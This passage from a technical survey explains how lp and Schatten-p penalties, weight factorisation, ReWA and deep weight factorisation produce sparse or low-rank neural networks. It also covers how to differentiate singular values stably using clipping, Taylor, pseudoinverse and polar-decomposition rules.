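Outmezguine and Levi therefore exempt biases and normalisation parameters, many of which start at zero, from the decay. Anyone who uses pWD on low-rank adapters, where one of the two factor matrices usually starts at zero, would have to do the same or change the initial values. To reduce the trapping, Outmezguine and Levi also suggest either starting with s = 1, which is ordinary weight decay, and letting s approach its best value slowly, or starting at p = 2 and lowering p during training, possibly with restarts. They tested neither on their networks.

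### Results with p-norm weight decay

The 2024 experiments used two small networks: ResNet18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, and NanoGPT, a six-layer character-level language model trained on a short file of Shakespeare for 5,000 steps. For each p, Outmezguine and Levi searched over learning rates and values of λ. The highest sparsity with less than a 2% loss in accuracy, relative to the best network trained with AdamW, was 94.4% for ResNet18 and 89.9% for NanoGPT. Some ResNet18 runs with 99.5% of weights at zero still classified more than 90% of images correctly.

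The main competitor was magnitude pruning, which repeatedly sets all weights below a cutoff to zero while AdamW trains the network. The best validation accuracies at or above each sparsity level were:

| Network and minimum sparsity | Magnitude pruning | pWD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 70% | 94.73% | 94.74% |
| ResNet18, 80% | 94.73% | 94.43% |
| ResNet18, 90% | 94.24% | 93.79% |
| NanoGPT, 80% | 58.97% | 57.93% |
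| NanoGPT, 90% | 57.07% | 56.49% |
| NanoGPT, 95% | 54.23% | 55.92% |

Pruning is simpler and does as well or better until sparsity is extreme. Each number is the best result from a search and has no error estimate, so gaps of a few tenths of a point may not be meaningful. Pruning also benefited from AdamW's ordinary weight decay, which limits large weights. When Outmezguine and Levi added a little ordinary decay to pWD at p = 0.8, NanoGPT reached 57.15% at 90% sparsity, slightly ahead of pruning.

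Powers below one gave the sparsest networks, but the most accurate ones were trained with powers between one and two. For ResNet18, the sum of accuracy and sparsity peaked near p = 1.2. A user who needs moderate sparsity may therefore have no reason to use a power below one.

### Later work

Two later projects trained sparse language models without an lp penalty with p below one. In *CAST*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) convert trained models of up to 13 billion parameters to a pattern that graphics processors can exploit, in which two of every four neighboring weights are zero. Their optimiser, AdamS, applies an l1 pull only to the two smallest weights in each group of four, which it reselects every ten steps. It adds the pull after Adam has averaged the data gradients, and they report that this prevents oscillation around zero. The pull's share of the update grows during training until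 it replaces the data gradient entirely.

LLaMA2-7B's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by only 0.09 after training on 2% as many tokens as were used to train the original model. The selective pull doesn't shrink large weights, which is the usual reason for choosing p below one. But it also fixes the share of zeros in advance, so the result can't show how many weights the model needs.

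*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most weights at zero so that people could trace their computations. Training zeroes the smallest weights after AdamW's step, which amounts to hard thresholding with a cutoff chosen to leave a target number of weights nonzero. It also keeps at least four nonzero values for each neuron or attention channel. The constant in Adam's divisor is 0.1, far above the usual 10^−8. As a result, d_i is nearly the same for all weights with gradients much smaller than 0.1, so cutting them by plain magnitude comes close to the correctly weighted step.

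Separating the decay from the gradient can also change which solution training finds, even with an ordinary squared penalty. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) compares coupled and decoupled decay in image classifiers whose weights are products of several factors. When the decay was part of Adam's gradient, more factors always strengthened the bias toward sparsity. With AdamW's decoupled decay, more factors strengthened this bias when the decay was strong but weakened it when the decay was weak.

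## Writing weights as products of factors

Proximal steps and p-norm weight decay handle the lp penalty's infinite slope with special update rules. Factorisation instead replaces each weight x with a product of K parameters, x = y_1·y_2·…·y_K, and puts an ordinary squared penalty on them. The gradient of that penalty stays small near zero, but its effect on x is that of an lp penalty with p = 2/K.

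### Why squared decay becomes an lp penalty

The average of nonnegative numbers is never below their geometric mean, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are equal. Applied to the squared factors, this gives

(1/K)·(y_1^2 + … + y_K^2) ≥ (y_1^2 · … · y_K^2)^(1/K) = |x|^(2/K).

For a given x, the minimum of (λ/K)·Σ y_k^2 is λ|x|^(2/K), reached when the factors are balanced, meaning that each has magnitude |x|^(1/K). Two factors give the l1 penalty, three give p = 2/3 and four give p = 1/2. For x = 0.0001 and K = 4, the balanced factors are 0.1 each, and their average square is 0.01, the square root of x. The factors 1, 1, 1 and 0.0001 have the same product but an average square of 0.75.

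Standard weight decay uses (λ/2)·Σ y_k^2, which corresponds to an lp penalty with weight λK/2. Adding factors while keeping λ fixed therefore increases the penalty's weight and lowers p.

*Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber et al., 2025) proves that the factorised objective and the lp objective have the same global and local minima. The factorised objective equals the lp objective at x plus λ times an imbalance term, which is zero when the factors are balanced and positive otherwise. The factors must therefore be balanced at any minimum, where the two objectives are equal.

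The correspondence is weaker for stationary points, where the gradient is zero. Xu and colleagues show that a stationary point of the factorised objective satisfies only the scaled condition from the smoothing theory, which the all-zero vector always meets. A training run that reaches a zero gradient may therefore not have found a useful solution.

### Products of matrices

Wang, Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap*, prove the matrix version. If W = W_1·W_2·…·W_L, then

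½(‖W_1‖^2 + … + ‖W_L‖^2) ≥ (L/2)·Σ s_i^(2/L),

where ‖·‖^2 is the sum of squared entries and the s_i are the singular values of W. Equality holds when every factor has singular values s_i^(1/L) and the singular vectors of neighboring factors line up. The inner dimensions must be at least the rank of W. For diag(4, 0.01) and L = 4, each balanced factor is diag(1.41, 0.32), with squared entries summing to 2.1. Half the total over four factors is 4.2, or twice the Schatten-0.5 penalty of 2.1 computed at the start.

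Ordinary weight decay is therefore already a low-rank penalty when applied to matrices that multiply each other with no nonlinearity in between. With two matrices, as in a low-rank adapter, the penalty is the nuclear norm of their product.

A product of L matrices gives only the powers p = 2/L. Giampouras, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2020), in *A novel variational form of the Schatten-p quasi-norm*, cover every p up to one by writing the matrix as a sum of rank-one terms u_i·v_i^T and penalising Σ(|u_i||v_i|)^p. This sum is at least the Schatten-p penalty of the matrix. The proof uses a 1976 theorem, which implies that for p ≤ 1 the penalty of a sum of two matrices is at most the sum of their penalties. Applying this to one term at a time gives the result, because the only nonzero singular value of u·v^T is |u||v|. The sum equals the Schatten-p penalty when the terms come from the SVD. For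 example, the 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are all 0.5 has one SVD term and a penalty of 1, while splitting it into its two columns gives 1.68 at p = 0.5.

This form needs no SVD, but it doesn't always remove the infinite slope. If u and v both have length r, the term equals r^(2p), and its slope stays bounded near r = 0 only when p is at least one half. Giampouras and colleagues avoid the problem by minimising upper bounds, as reweighting does. A version of this form also appears in parameter decomposition.

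Local minima of the factored problem carry over to the original matrix problem if the factors' columns are perpendicular and outnumber the rank of the solution. But a new rank-one term always has a local minimum at zero, so a run that starts with too few columns can't add more by taking small steps. The method therefore takes the leading singular vectors of the unexplained part of the data and tests whether a finite step in that direction lowers the objective. In the simplest case, the test compares the largest singular value of that part with the proximal threshold.

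They tested this on noisy 500 × 500 matrices of rank 20 with 40% of the entries missing. At p = 0.5, starting with 10 columns gave a relative error of 0.53 and a rank of 10. Adding the rank-one test lowered the error to 0.22 and raised the rank to 20. Starting with 30 columns gave an error of 0.12 and the correct rank with or without the test, so it is safer to start with too many columns than too few.

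*Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (Scarvelis and Solomon, 2024) applies a related method to a whole network, encouraging it to respond to fewer directions by penalising the nuclear norm of its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. For a network that maps 1024 × 1024 color images to images of the same size, storing this matrix would take nearly 40 terabytes. Scarvelis and Solomon instead split the network into two functions applied in turn and penalise half the sum of the squared entries of the two Jacobians. They prove that this gives the same optimal value when the functions are flexible enough. They estimate the sums by adding small noise to each function's input and measuring how much its output changes, which requires two extra function evaluations per sample. Splitting the network into three functions would similarly bound the Schatten-2/3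 penalty, but they prove equivalence only for the nuclear norm (p = 1).

### The gradient now vanishes near zero

By the chain rule, the data gradient for one factor is f'(x) times the product of the other factors. If the factors are balanced, a small gradient step with learning rate α changes x by about

−α·K·|x|^(2−p)·f'(x) − 2αλx, with p = 2/K.

This is a gradient step on the lp objective with a separate learning rate, αK|x|^(2−p), for each weight. The rate falls fast enough near zero to cancel the growth of the penalty's slope, so the penalty removes a constant fraction 2αλ of x at each step and can't throw the weight across zero. But the same factor also scales down the data gradient:

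| Factors | Power | x = 0.1 | x = 0.01 | x = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | No lp penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| K = 2 | p = 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| K = 3 | p = 2/3 | 0.14 | 0.006 | 0.00001 |
| K = 4 | p = 1/2 | 0.13 | 0.004 | 0.000004 |

For large weights, the multiplier can instead be too large. At K = 4 and x = 10 it is 126, so a learning rate that suits small weights may be unstable for large ones.

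Xu and colleagues give an example in which a weight never crosses zero. The loss is (x − 1)^2 with no penalty, x equals y^K for an odd K, and y starts at −1. Leaving out the constant K from the chain rule, each step is

y ← y − 2η·y^(K−1)·(y^K − 1).

With K = 3 and a learning rate η of 0.1, y goes through −1, −0.60, −0.51, −0.45 and −0.41, and after 1,000 steps it is still about −0.005. For any η below 1/4, y stays between −1 and 0 forever. Gradient descent on x would cross zero easily, so the factorisation alone keeps y from crossing zero. If the update drops the factor y^(K−1), y goes through −1, −0.60, −0.36, −0.15 and 0.05 and then converges to 1.

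This example uses a single number y for all the factors. If the factors are separate and unequal, their product can move away from zero. In the earlier example ½(x − 10)^2 + |x|^0.5, with its barrier at 0.0025, four factors of 1, 1, 1 and 0 have a product of zero, but the last factor has a data gradient of −10. One step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the product to about 0.1, well past the barrier. If all four factors are 0, none of them moves. Kolb and colleagues prove that balanced factors stay balanced under stochastic gradient descent and that a weight whose factors are all zero stays at zero. They therefore advise against starting factorised biases at zero.

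When a weight x is the product of two factors m and w, with m^2 − w^2 = β, the data gradient moves x at a rate proportional to m^2 + w^2, which equals √(4x^2 + β^2). This lets x cross zero as long as β isn't zero. Weight decay and gradient noise both shrink β during training, which makes crossing harder. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) counter this in *Sign-In to the Lottery* by resetting β to 1 at regular intervals early in training, without changing the product.

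They use this method to train networks whose zeros are fixed in advance, and their measurements show why weights need to be able to cross zero. A ResNet-50 image classifier that reached 90% sparsity during training scored 74.7% on ImageNet. Retraining it from random values with the same weights removed gave 70.6%. Retraining from the final signs with random magnitudes gave 74.9%, while the final magnitudes with random signs gave 70.9%. Signs taken from epoch 10 gave 74.0%. A factorised network that can't change signs early in training may therefore lose several points of accuracy.

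### ReWA

Xu and colleagues designed ReWA to keep the factorisation's bounded penalty gradient while weakening the trap at zero. It stores one number y per weight, for an odd K, and works as follows:

1. Set y to the K-th root of the initial weight, keeping its sign.
2. Compute x = y^K and the data gradient g with respect to x.
3. Replace y with (1 − λη)·y − η·y^M·[y^(K−1)/(y^(K−1) + ε)]·g.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and return y^K at the end.

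With M = K − 1 and ε = 0, this is the tied factorisation again, up to a constant. A smaller M weakens the scaling near zero. At a nonzero resting point, the decay λy must cancel the data term. Solving for g and integrating over x gives the implicit penalty

λ·[K/(K + 1 − M)]·|x|^(1+(1−M)/K) + λε·[K/(2 − M)]·|x|^((2−M)/K).

For ε = 0 the power is p = 1 + (1 − M)/K, which is below one only if M is above one. A large K therefore does not by itself make p small. The CIFAR-10 experiments use K = 9 and M = 2, which gives p = 8/9, while nine ordinary factors would give p = 2/9. On ImageNet the best setting was K = 3, M = 2 and ε = 0.001. The first term then has p = 2/3, and the second becomes the log penalty λε·log|x|, which pulls more strongly than the first on weights below about 0.00003.

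In ReWA, the settings that favor sparsity also make it harder for a weight to cross zero. The example that crossed zero used M = 0, for which p is above one and the penalty doesn't favor exact zeros. When M is above one, the update again vanishes at zero, and only a large step can cross. With M = 2 and ε = 0, a weight changes sign in one step only if η|y||g| exceeds about 1. At K = 9 and a learning rate of 0.256, a weight of 0.002 (y = 0.5) needs a data slope of about 8. With the plain tied factorization it would need about 500, so ReWA helps a great deal, but 8 is still steep for a single weight. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that crossing depends on a large learning rate early in training. Momentum, which they also use, may help carry weights across.

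Their convergence theorem covers exact gradients and a decreasing learning rate, and it again guarantees only the scaled condition.

The CIFAR-10 experiments train ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and then zero all weights below a cutoff. ReWA combined with AdamW gave these results:

| Share of weights at zero | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90.3% | 91.61% |
| 98.1% | 91.58% |
| 98.8% | 91.45% |
| 99.2% | 90.30% |
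| 99.4% | 82.33% |

Accuracy hardly changes up to 98.8% sparsity, but it starts lower than in Outmezguine and Levi's experiments, where p-norm weight decay reached 93.79% accuracy at 90% sparsity or more on the same architecture. The training recipes differ, so the gap doesn't show which method is better. Adam divides updates by past gradient sizes, which cancels much of the factor y^M, so p = 8/9 doesn't describe these runs.

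With plain stochastic gradient descent, ReWA kept competitive accuracy up to about 99% sparsity. The variant without the adaptive rate did worse, but its listed settings, M = 0 and ε = 0, correspond to p = 10/9. The comparison therefore shows that a power below one beats a power above one, but not that ReWA beats ordinary factorised training at the same power.

Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 88 epochs with a weight decay of 0.00005. They plotted accuracy against compression but did not report the values. Weight decay clearly improved this trade-off, and ε = 0.001 worked better than 0.000001 or zero. On a synthetic regression with 10,000 inputs, only one of them relevant, ReWA's solution was about as sparse as that of a standard LASSO solver, and both were sparser than the solution from gradient descent on the l1 penalty.

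### Deep weight factorization

Kolb and colleagues keep the K factors separate and make the method work by changing the initial values and the learning rate.

Standard initial values fail because the product of several small random numbers is much smaller than any of them. In a layer with 100 inputs, a common rule gives weights a standard deviation of 0.1. If each of four factors has that standard deviation, their product has a standard deviation of 0.0001, and the signal nearly vanishes after a few layers. Giving each factor a standard deviation of 0.1^(1/4), or about 0.56, brings the product's back to 0.1, but then a few products are very large and most are so close to zero that they barely change during training. Restricting each factor's magnitude to a range as well prevents any product from starting too close to zero or above twice the intended standard deviation.

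The learning rate must be large at first. In one small network with K = 4, low and high learning rates gave the same accuracy, but the high rate set 99.4% of the weights to zero and the low rate produced no sparsity. Slow decay at the low rate explains at least part of this difference. Each step removes a fraction 2αλ of a weight, so shrinking it from 0.01 to 10^−8 takes about 69,000 steps at α = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, and ten times as many at α = 0.01. Kolb and colleagues also suspect that gradient noise, which grows with the learning rate, pushes factors toward zero. A high rate throughout training made the network sparse but inaccurate, so the rate must fall later. The best starting value was just below the point where training became unstable.

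They measured how many times smaller a network could get while staying within five percentage points of the dense network's accuracy:

| Network and data | K = 2 (p = 1) | K = 3 (p = 2/3) | K = 4 (p = 1/2) | Magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, Fashion-MNIST | 141 | 506 | 486 | 156 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 466 | 573 | 445 | 211 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 484 | 440 | 215 | 37 |
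| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 60 | 67 | 13 | 60 |

Going from p = 1 to p = 2/3 helped greatly on the small network. On the three larger ones it helped by at most 23%, and on VGG-19 it hurt. At p = 1/2, all three larger networks did worse than at p = 1. Using more than four factors made training harder without increasing sparsity. In principle, the minima at p = 1/2 should be at least as sparse as those at p = 1, so the vanishing gradient is a likely cause of the worse results, though λ and the learning rate may also have suited some depths better than others.

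Part of the benefit comes from the factorisation rather than from a lower power in the penalty. In theory, training with two factors applies the same penalty as ordinary l1. But on Fashion-MNIST at 80% accuracy, networks trained with an ordinary l1 penalty and then pruned needed twice as many weights as networks trained with two factors, and three times as many as networks trained with three.

Kolb and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent, for which weight decay and a squared penalty are equivalent. They differ under AdamW, and the rule p = 2/K no longer holds. This fits the finding in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* that, under AdamW, extra factors favor sparsity only when the decay is strong.

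## Differentiating singular values safely

Instead of factorising a matrix, training code can compute its SVD at every step, sum the singular values raised to the power p, and differentiate the sum automatically. The gradients often explode, for two reasons that are easy to confuse.

The penalty's own slope, p·s^(p−1), grows without bound as a singular value s nears zero. The spectral-gap term, 1/(s_i^2 − s_j^2), grows without bound as two singular values approach each other, whatever their size. It comes from the derivative of the singular vectors, so it matters only when the loss depends on those vectors. At p = 0.5, either can be large without the other:

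| Two singular values | Largest penalty slope | Spectral-gap term |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000001 and 1 | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| 1 and 10^−8 | 5,000 | 1 |
| 2 × 10^−8 and 10^−8 | 5,000 | 3 × 10^15 |

The last row is typical of a low-rank matrix after rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. The penalty's slope and the gap term need separate fixes, because smoothing the penalty does not repair the gap term.

### The penalty gradient has no gap term

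Take a square matrix W = U S V^T and change it slightly by dW. The product rule gives

dW = dU·S·V^T + U·dS·V^T + U·S·dV^T.

Multiplying by U^T on the left and V on the right turns this into

U^T·dW·V = A·S + dS − S·B, where A = U^T·dU and B = V^T·dV.

The columns of U stay perpendicular and keep length one, which forces A_ij = −A_ji. The diagonal of A is therefore zero, and so is the diagonal of B. On the diagonal of the whole equation, only dS remains:

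ds_i = u_i^T·dW·v_i.

Zhang and Hu (2024), in *Differentiable SVD based on Moore-Penrose Pseudoinverse for Inverse Imaging Problems*, derive the same relation. It doesn't involve any other singular value, so a near-tie can't make it large. The penalty changes by the sum of p·s_i^(p−1)·ds_i, and its gradient with respect to W is therefore

U·diag(p·s_i^(p−1))·V^T.

For the values 1.000001 and 1, both slopes are about 0.5. If the values are exactly equal, the matching columns of U and V are not unique, because applying the same rotation to both pairs gives another valid SVD. The slopes are then equal too, so the rotation cancels and the gradient stays the same. If a penalty applied only to the smallest singular values, its gradient at a tie would still be bounded but would depend on an arbitrary choice of columns.

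The documentation of PyTorch's *torch.linalg.svd* recommends `svdvals` for code that needs only the singular values, and calls its gradients "always numerically stable". That is true of the singular values themselves, but the penalty then raises them to a power below one, which has an infinite slope at zero. With a vector penalty, a zero entry corrupts only its own gradient entry, whereas here the multiplication by U and V^T fills the whole gradient matrix with infinities and NaNs.

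Differentiating the penalty's gradient, for example to measure curvature, can bring back the gap term. The gradient contains U and V, so the software usually runs the second backward pass through the singular vectors.

### Where the gap enters

Write P for U^T·dW·V. Away from the diagonal, each pair of singular values gives two equations:

s_j·A_ij − s_i·B_ij = P_ij
−s_i·A_ij + s_j·B_ij = P_ji

Their solution is

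A_ij = (s_j·P_ij + s_i·P_ji) / (s_j^2 − s_i^2),

and B_ij is the same with s_i and s_j exchanged in the numerator. A and B describe how fast the singular vectors turn. The division by the gap is not a numerical artefact, because the vectors really do turn that fast. Adding one millionth to both off-diagonal entries of diag(1.000001, 1) turns its singular vectors by about 32 degrees.

Let gU, gs and gV be the gradients of the loss with respect to the singular vectors and values. The general backward formula, which James Townsend derived in 2016 and Parkina, Tsyganov and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Differentiable SVD on GPU via Polar Decomposition*, restate, is the sum of four terms:

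1. U·diag(gs)·V^T
2. U·[F∘(U^T·gU − gU^T·U)]·S·V^T
3. U·S·[F∘(V^T·gV − gV^T·V)]·V^T
4. (I − UU^T)·gU·S^(−1)·V^T + U·S^(−1)·gV^T·(I − VV^T)

Here ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and F_ij = 1/(s_j^2 − s_i^2), with zeros on the diagonal. The gap appears only in terms 2 and 3. A loss that uses only the singular values has gU = gV = 0, so only term 1 remains. Term 4 vanishes for square matrices. For rectangular matrices it contains 1/s_i, which also produces large gradients when the matrix is nearly low-rank.

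This formula explains the warnings in PyTorch's documentation, which states that gradients passing through U or V are finite only if no singular value repeats and, for a rectangular matrix, none is zero. The page for the older function, *torch.svd*, requires nonzero singular values for every matrix. The formula supports the newer wording, because a square matrix with a single zero singular value has no infinite term.

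PyTorch's documentation also warns that the signs of the singular vectors are arbitrary. Flipping u_i and v_i together leaves W unchanged, so different hardware can return different signs. A loss must therefore have the same value for either choice of sign. The squared inner product of u_1 and a known direction meets this requirement, but the inner product itself changes sign when u_1 does.

### Zero singular values and the smoothed trace

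When a singular value is exactly zero, its singular vectors u_i and v_i can be chosen independently. Flipping the sign of u_i alone leaves W unchanged but reverses u_i·v_i^T. The gradient formula multiplies this matrix by the penalty's slope at zero, so any nonzero slope adds a term with an arbitrary direction. A smoothed penalty on singular values therefore needs a slope of zero at zero, not just a finite one.

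The shifted form, (s + ε)^p, fails this test, although it works for the entries of a vector. Vector code first takes the absolute value of each entry, and PyTorch sets the derivative of the absolute value to 0 at zero. Singular values are never negative, so code for them normally skips the absolute value and returns the full slope at zero, p·ε^(p−1). For the all-zero matrix with p = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the gradient is 15.8·I if the SVD routine returns U = V = I, but −15.8·I if it returns the equally valid U = I, V = −I. A plain gradient step would therefore move the matrix off zero in a direction that depends only on the SVD routine.

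The root form has a slope of zero at zero. Summed over all singular values of a matrix X, it equals

trace((X^T·X + ε^2·I)^(p/2)),

with one constant ε^p for each missing singular value if X has more columns than rows. The derivative of the trace of a matrix power follows the ordinary power rule, so the gradient is

p·X·(X^T·X + ε^2·I)^(p/2−1) = U·diag(p·s_i·(s_i^2 + ε^2)^(p/2−1))·V^T.

The matrix power in this gradient is the weight matrix that Mohan and Fazel recompute in each round of reweighting. For a singular value of 10^−8 and p = 0.5, setting ε = 0.001 reduces the coefficient from 5,000 to 0.00016.

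Evaluating the trace formula by computing X^T·X is risky because it squares the singular values. In 32-bit arithmetic, singular values below roughly 0.0003 times the largest are then lost in rounding error. Parkina and colleagues found that an SVD computed from X^T·X began to lose accuracy when the largest singular value was 100 times the smallest, and had large errors at 1,000 times. If ε is also below the 0.0003 threshold, rounding can make an eigenvalue negative, and raising it to a fractional power gives NaN. Applying (s^2 + ε^2)^(p/2) to the output of `svdvals` is safer. Computing the matrix power from eigenvectors and differentiating through them would introduce gap terms that the penalty's gradient does not otherwise have.

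As with vector entries, the root form leaves small singular values nonzero. *Schatten-p Quasi-Norm Regularized Matrix Optimization via Iterative Reweighted Singular Value Minimization* (2014) makes the same point about reweighted least squares, which usually gives a low-rank solution only after someone thresholds the singular values. The accuracy of the SVD limits how low that threshold can go. On 4096 × 4096 matrices of rank 64, Parkina and colleagues measured these relative errors after multiplying the factors back together:

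| SVD routine on an Nvidia GPU | Relative error |
|---|---|
| QR-based | 0.000001 |
| Jacobi | 0.0001 |
| Their polar method, 32-bit | 0.000003 |
| Their polar method, reduced precision | 0.0008 |

On these GPUs, PyTorch tries the Jacobi routine first by default, but its documentation recommends the QR-based one, `driver="gesvd"`, when precision matters. PyTorch may set a different tolerance from the one in this test, so anyone who counts singular values near 0.0001 should first run the routine on a matrix of known rank.

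### When the gap cancels

Some losses contain U and V but don't depend on the individual singular vectors. A clear example is a loss computed from UV^T, which is W with every singular value replaced by 1. UV^T is the gradient of the nuclear norm, and when W has a positive determinant it is also the rotation closest to W. *Training Without Orthogonalization, Inference With SVD* (Choy, 2026) analyses UV^T for networks that predict object orientation as 3 × 3 matrices.

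A small change in W changes UV^T by U(A − B)V^T. Subtracting the two solutions above gives

A_ij − B_ij = (P_ij − P_ji) / (s_i + s_j).

The difference s_j − s_i cancels from the numerator and denominator. Choy shows that the derivative of UV^T multiplies changes in W by 2/(s_i + s_j), with one factor for each pair of singular values, and maps all other changes to zero. For singular values of 1.000001 and 1, the factor is about 1, while the spectral-gap term is 500,000. The derivative becomes large only when two singular values are both near zero. UV^T does not jump when two singular values trade places, because the matching columns of U and V trade places together, though Choy writes that it does.

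The same cancellation works for any matrix U·diag(h(s))·V^T, where h is a smooth function of one singular value. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to this matrix, and split U^T·G·V into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. The correct backward pass multiplies entry (i, j) of the two parts by

(h(s_i) − h(s_j)) / (s_i − s_j) and (h(s_i) + h(s_j)) / (s_i + s_j).

When two singular values are equal, the left-hand factor becomes the ordinary derivative h'(s). For singular-value thresholding at p = 1, neither factor exceeds 1, so a network containing this operation has a well-behaved gradient. At p = 0.5, the thresholding rule jumps, so the left-hand factor can be large. With c = 0.1, the singular values 0.324 and 0.322 lie on either side of the jump and give a factor of about 108.

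Automatic differentiation doesn't use these cancellations. It computes the contributions of U and V separately, each with its own gap term, and then adds two huge numbers that should nearly cancel. The result is partly rounding error, and at an exact tie it is NaN. A custom backward function that uses the two factors directly avoids the problem.

Choy recommends leaving the SVD projection out of training. The network then learns the nine matrix entries directly, and the SVD turns them into a rotation only at inference. Proximal steps likewise never differentiate the SVD.

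### Clipping and Taylor expansion

A loss that depends on individual singular vectors needs a rule for singular values that are close or equal. The simplest rule limits the entries of F. Clipping replaces entries above a limit with the limit. According to Zhang and Hu, TensorFlow replaces infinite entries with zero. Both methods leave the gradient unchanged when the singular values are far enough apart.

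Clipping can change the gradient's direction because it shrinks the large entries but not the small ones. *Robust Differentiable SVD* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the columns of the factor matrix can rotate by as much as 45 degrees. Scaling down the whole gradient would preserve its direction, but this fails when two singular values are exactly equal, because infinity divided by infinity gives NaN.

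They work with covariance matrices, which are symmetric and have eigenvalues l_i. The gap term is then 1/(l_i − l_j). With x = l_j/l_i and l_i the larger eigenvalue, it equals (1/l_i)·1/(1 − x), and they replace it with the start of its Taylor series:

(1/l_i)·(1 + x + x^2 + … + x^K).

When two eigenvalues are equal, this is (K + 1)/l_i instead of infinity. Adding a small ε to every eigenvalue keeps l_i away from zero and limits the gradient to n(K + 1)/ε times the incoming gradient, where n is the number of eigenvalues.

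The series discards a share x^(K+1) of the true term. At the recommended K = 9, the discarded share is 0.1% at x = 0.5, 20% at x = 0.85 and 90% at x = 0.99. The rule therefore changes every gradient, but only slightly when the ratio between eigenvalues is large. Choy quotes a worst-case error in direction of 5.71 degrees for K = 9, provided the largest eigenvalue makes up at least half of the total.

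They tried 18 times per matrix size to train an image classifier that whitens its features (removes the correlations between them). Training with the exact formula failed more than half the time for 4 × 4 matrices and every time for larger ones, but training with the Taylor rule finished. However, whitening uses the matrix V·diag(l_i^(−1/2))·V^T, in which the gap terms cancel in exact arithmetic. The failures therefore came from the order in which the software did the calculation, and a backward pass written for the whole matrix would not need a Taylor series.

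### The pseudoinverse rule

Zhang and Hu trace the failure at ties to the pair of equations for A_ij and B_ij. When s_i = s_j = s, the equations become equivalent and determine only the difference A_ij − B_ij. They propose using the solution with the smallest norm, which the Moore-Penrose pseudoinverse gives, and keeping the exact formula for all other pairs. In 32-bit arithmetic, they treat two values as tied only when the gap term exceeds about 10^30. The rule therefore almost never changes a gradient that is already finite, but it also leaves very large gradients unchanged.

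Parkina and colleagues point out an error in Zhang and Hu's published formula. It assigns all of the rotation to U, whereas the correct pseudoinverse divides it equally between U and V. At the identity matrix, where U = V, the formula therefore gives a zero gradient for a loss that depends only on V, but a nonzero gradient for the same loss applied to U.

This asymmetry matters less in the application they had in mind, which is singular-value thresholding inside a network that reconstructs images. They compared each rule's 32-bit gradients with 64-bit ones on 1,000 small matrices with two almost equal singular values. The summed errors were:

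| Operation on the singular values | Zeroing or clipping | Taylor | Pseudoinverse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,412.5 | 1,828.6 | 38.9 |
| Hard thresholding | 1,086.6 | 6,045.1 | 30.2 |
| Soft thresholding | 1,347.7 | 1,663.8 | 640.3 |

The two-factor formula explains the pattern. At a tie, Zhang and Hu's rule multiplies both parts of the gradient by h(s)/s. When h leaves the kept values unchanged, this factor is 1, which is correct for both parts. For soft thresholding, the factor is (s − c)/s, which is correct for the antisymmetric part, but the symmetric part should be multiplied by 1. The 64-bit gradients are an imperfect reference because the two singular values differed by only a few rounding units.

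In actual training, the choice of repair made little difference to image quality. All the repairs produced usable networks for color images, but PyTorch's own SVD gradient did not. With half of the measurements available, zeroing, clipping and the pseudoinverse rule all reached 34.77 decibels, and the Taylor rule reached 34.58. With 10% of the measurements, the Taylor rule was slightly ahead at 25.50 decibels, compared with 25.43 for the pseudoinverse rule and 25.38 for clipping.

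### The pseudo-gradient and the polar decomposition

Parkina and colleagues split the SVD into two steps. They first compute the polar decomposition W = QH, where Q = UV^T and H = V S V^T is symmetric, and then find the eigenvectors of H. The backward pass through the polar decomposition contains only 1/(s_i + s_j) and the inverse of H, so close singular values don't make it unstable. The factor 1/(s_i − s_j) appears only in the eigenvector step.

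One paper replaces 1/d, where d is the gap between two values, with d/(d^2 + ε^2). The replacement is 99% of the exact term when the gap is 10ε, half of it when the gap is ε, and zero at a tie. As ε goes to zero, the result approaches what the paper calls the pseudo-gradient. This equals the exact gradient when all values differ and ignores rotations within a group of tied values.

They tested the rules on 4096 × 4096 matrices with singular values 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 4,095, plus one more value slightly above the last. The loss was a random linear function of U, S and V. The average gradient lengths were:

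| Gap between the two largest values | Exact formula | Taylor | Polar with ε = 10^−8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 49 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 49 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 5,500 | 49 | 5,500 |
| 0.00001 | NaN | 49 | 66 |

The Taylor rule gives 49 even at a gap of 1 because it depends on ratios. The values 4,000 and 4,001 differ by 1, but their ratio is so close to 1 that the series omits more than 99% of the exact term.

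With ε = 10^−8, the new formula barely changes the term for a gap of 0.00001, which would still be about 100,000. The drop to 66 in the last column therefore suggests that the two computed values had rounded to the same number. At this setting, the method removes the NaN at exact ties but not the large gradients near them. Limiting those gradients requires a larger ε, chosen to suit the scale of the matrix.

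For low-rank matrices, the smoothing in the polar step matters more. With ε = 10^−8, their algorithm halves 1/(s_i + s_j) when the two singular values sum to 0.1, and halves 1/s at s = 0.01. In a weight matrix whose largest singular value is 1, this can noticeably change the gradients of small singular values even when they are well separated. This effect could not appear in the test, because the smallest singular value there was 1.

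The polar method is also faster, because it relies on matrix multiplications, which suit graphics processors. For medium-sized and large matrices, its SVD ran up to twice as fast as the best alternative of similar accuracy. In a training run that learned how strongly to truncate a language model's activations, switching from the Taylor rule to this method cut the time per step from 75.09 to 55.62 seconds.

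### A test for any repair

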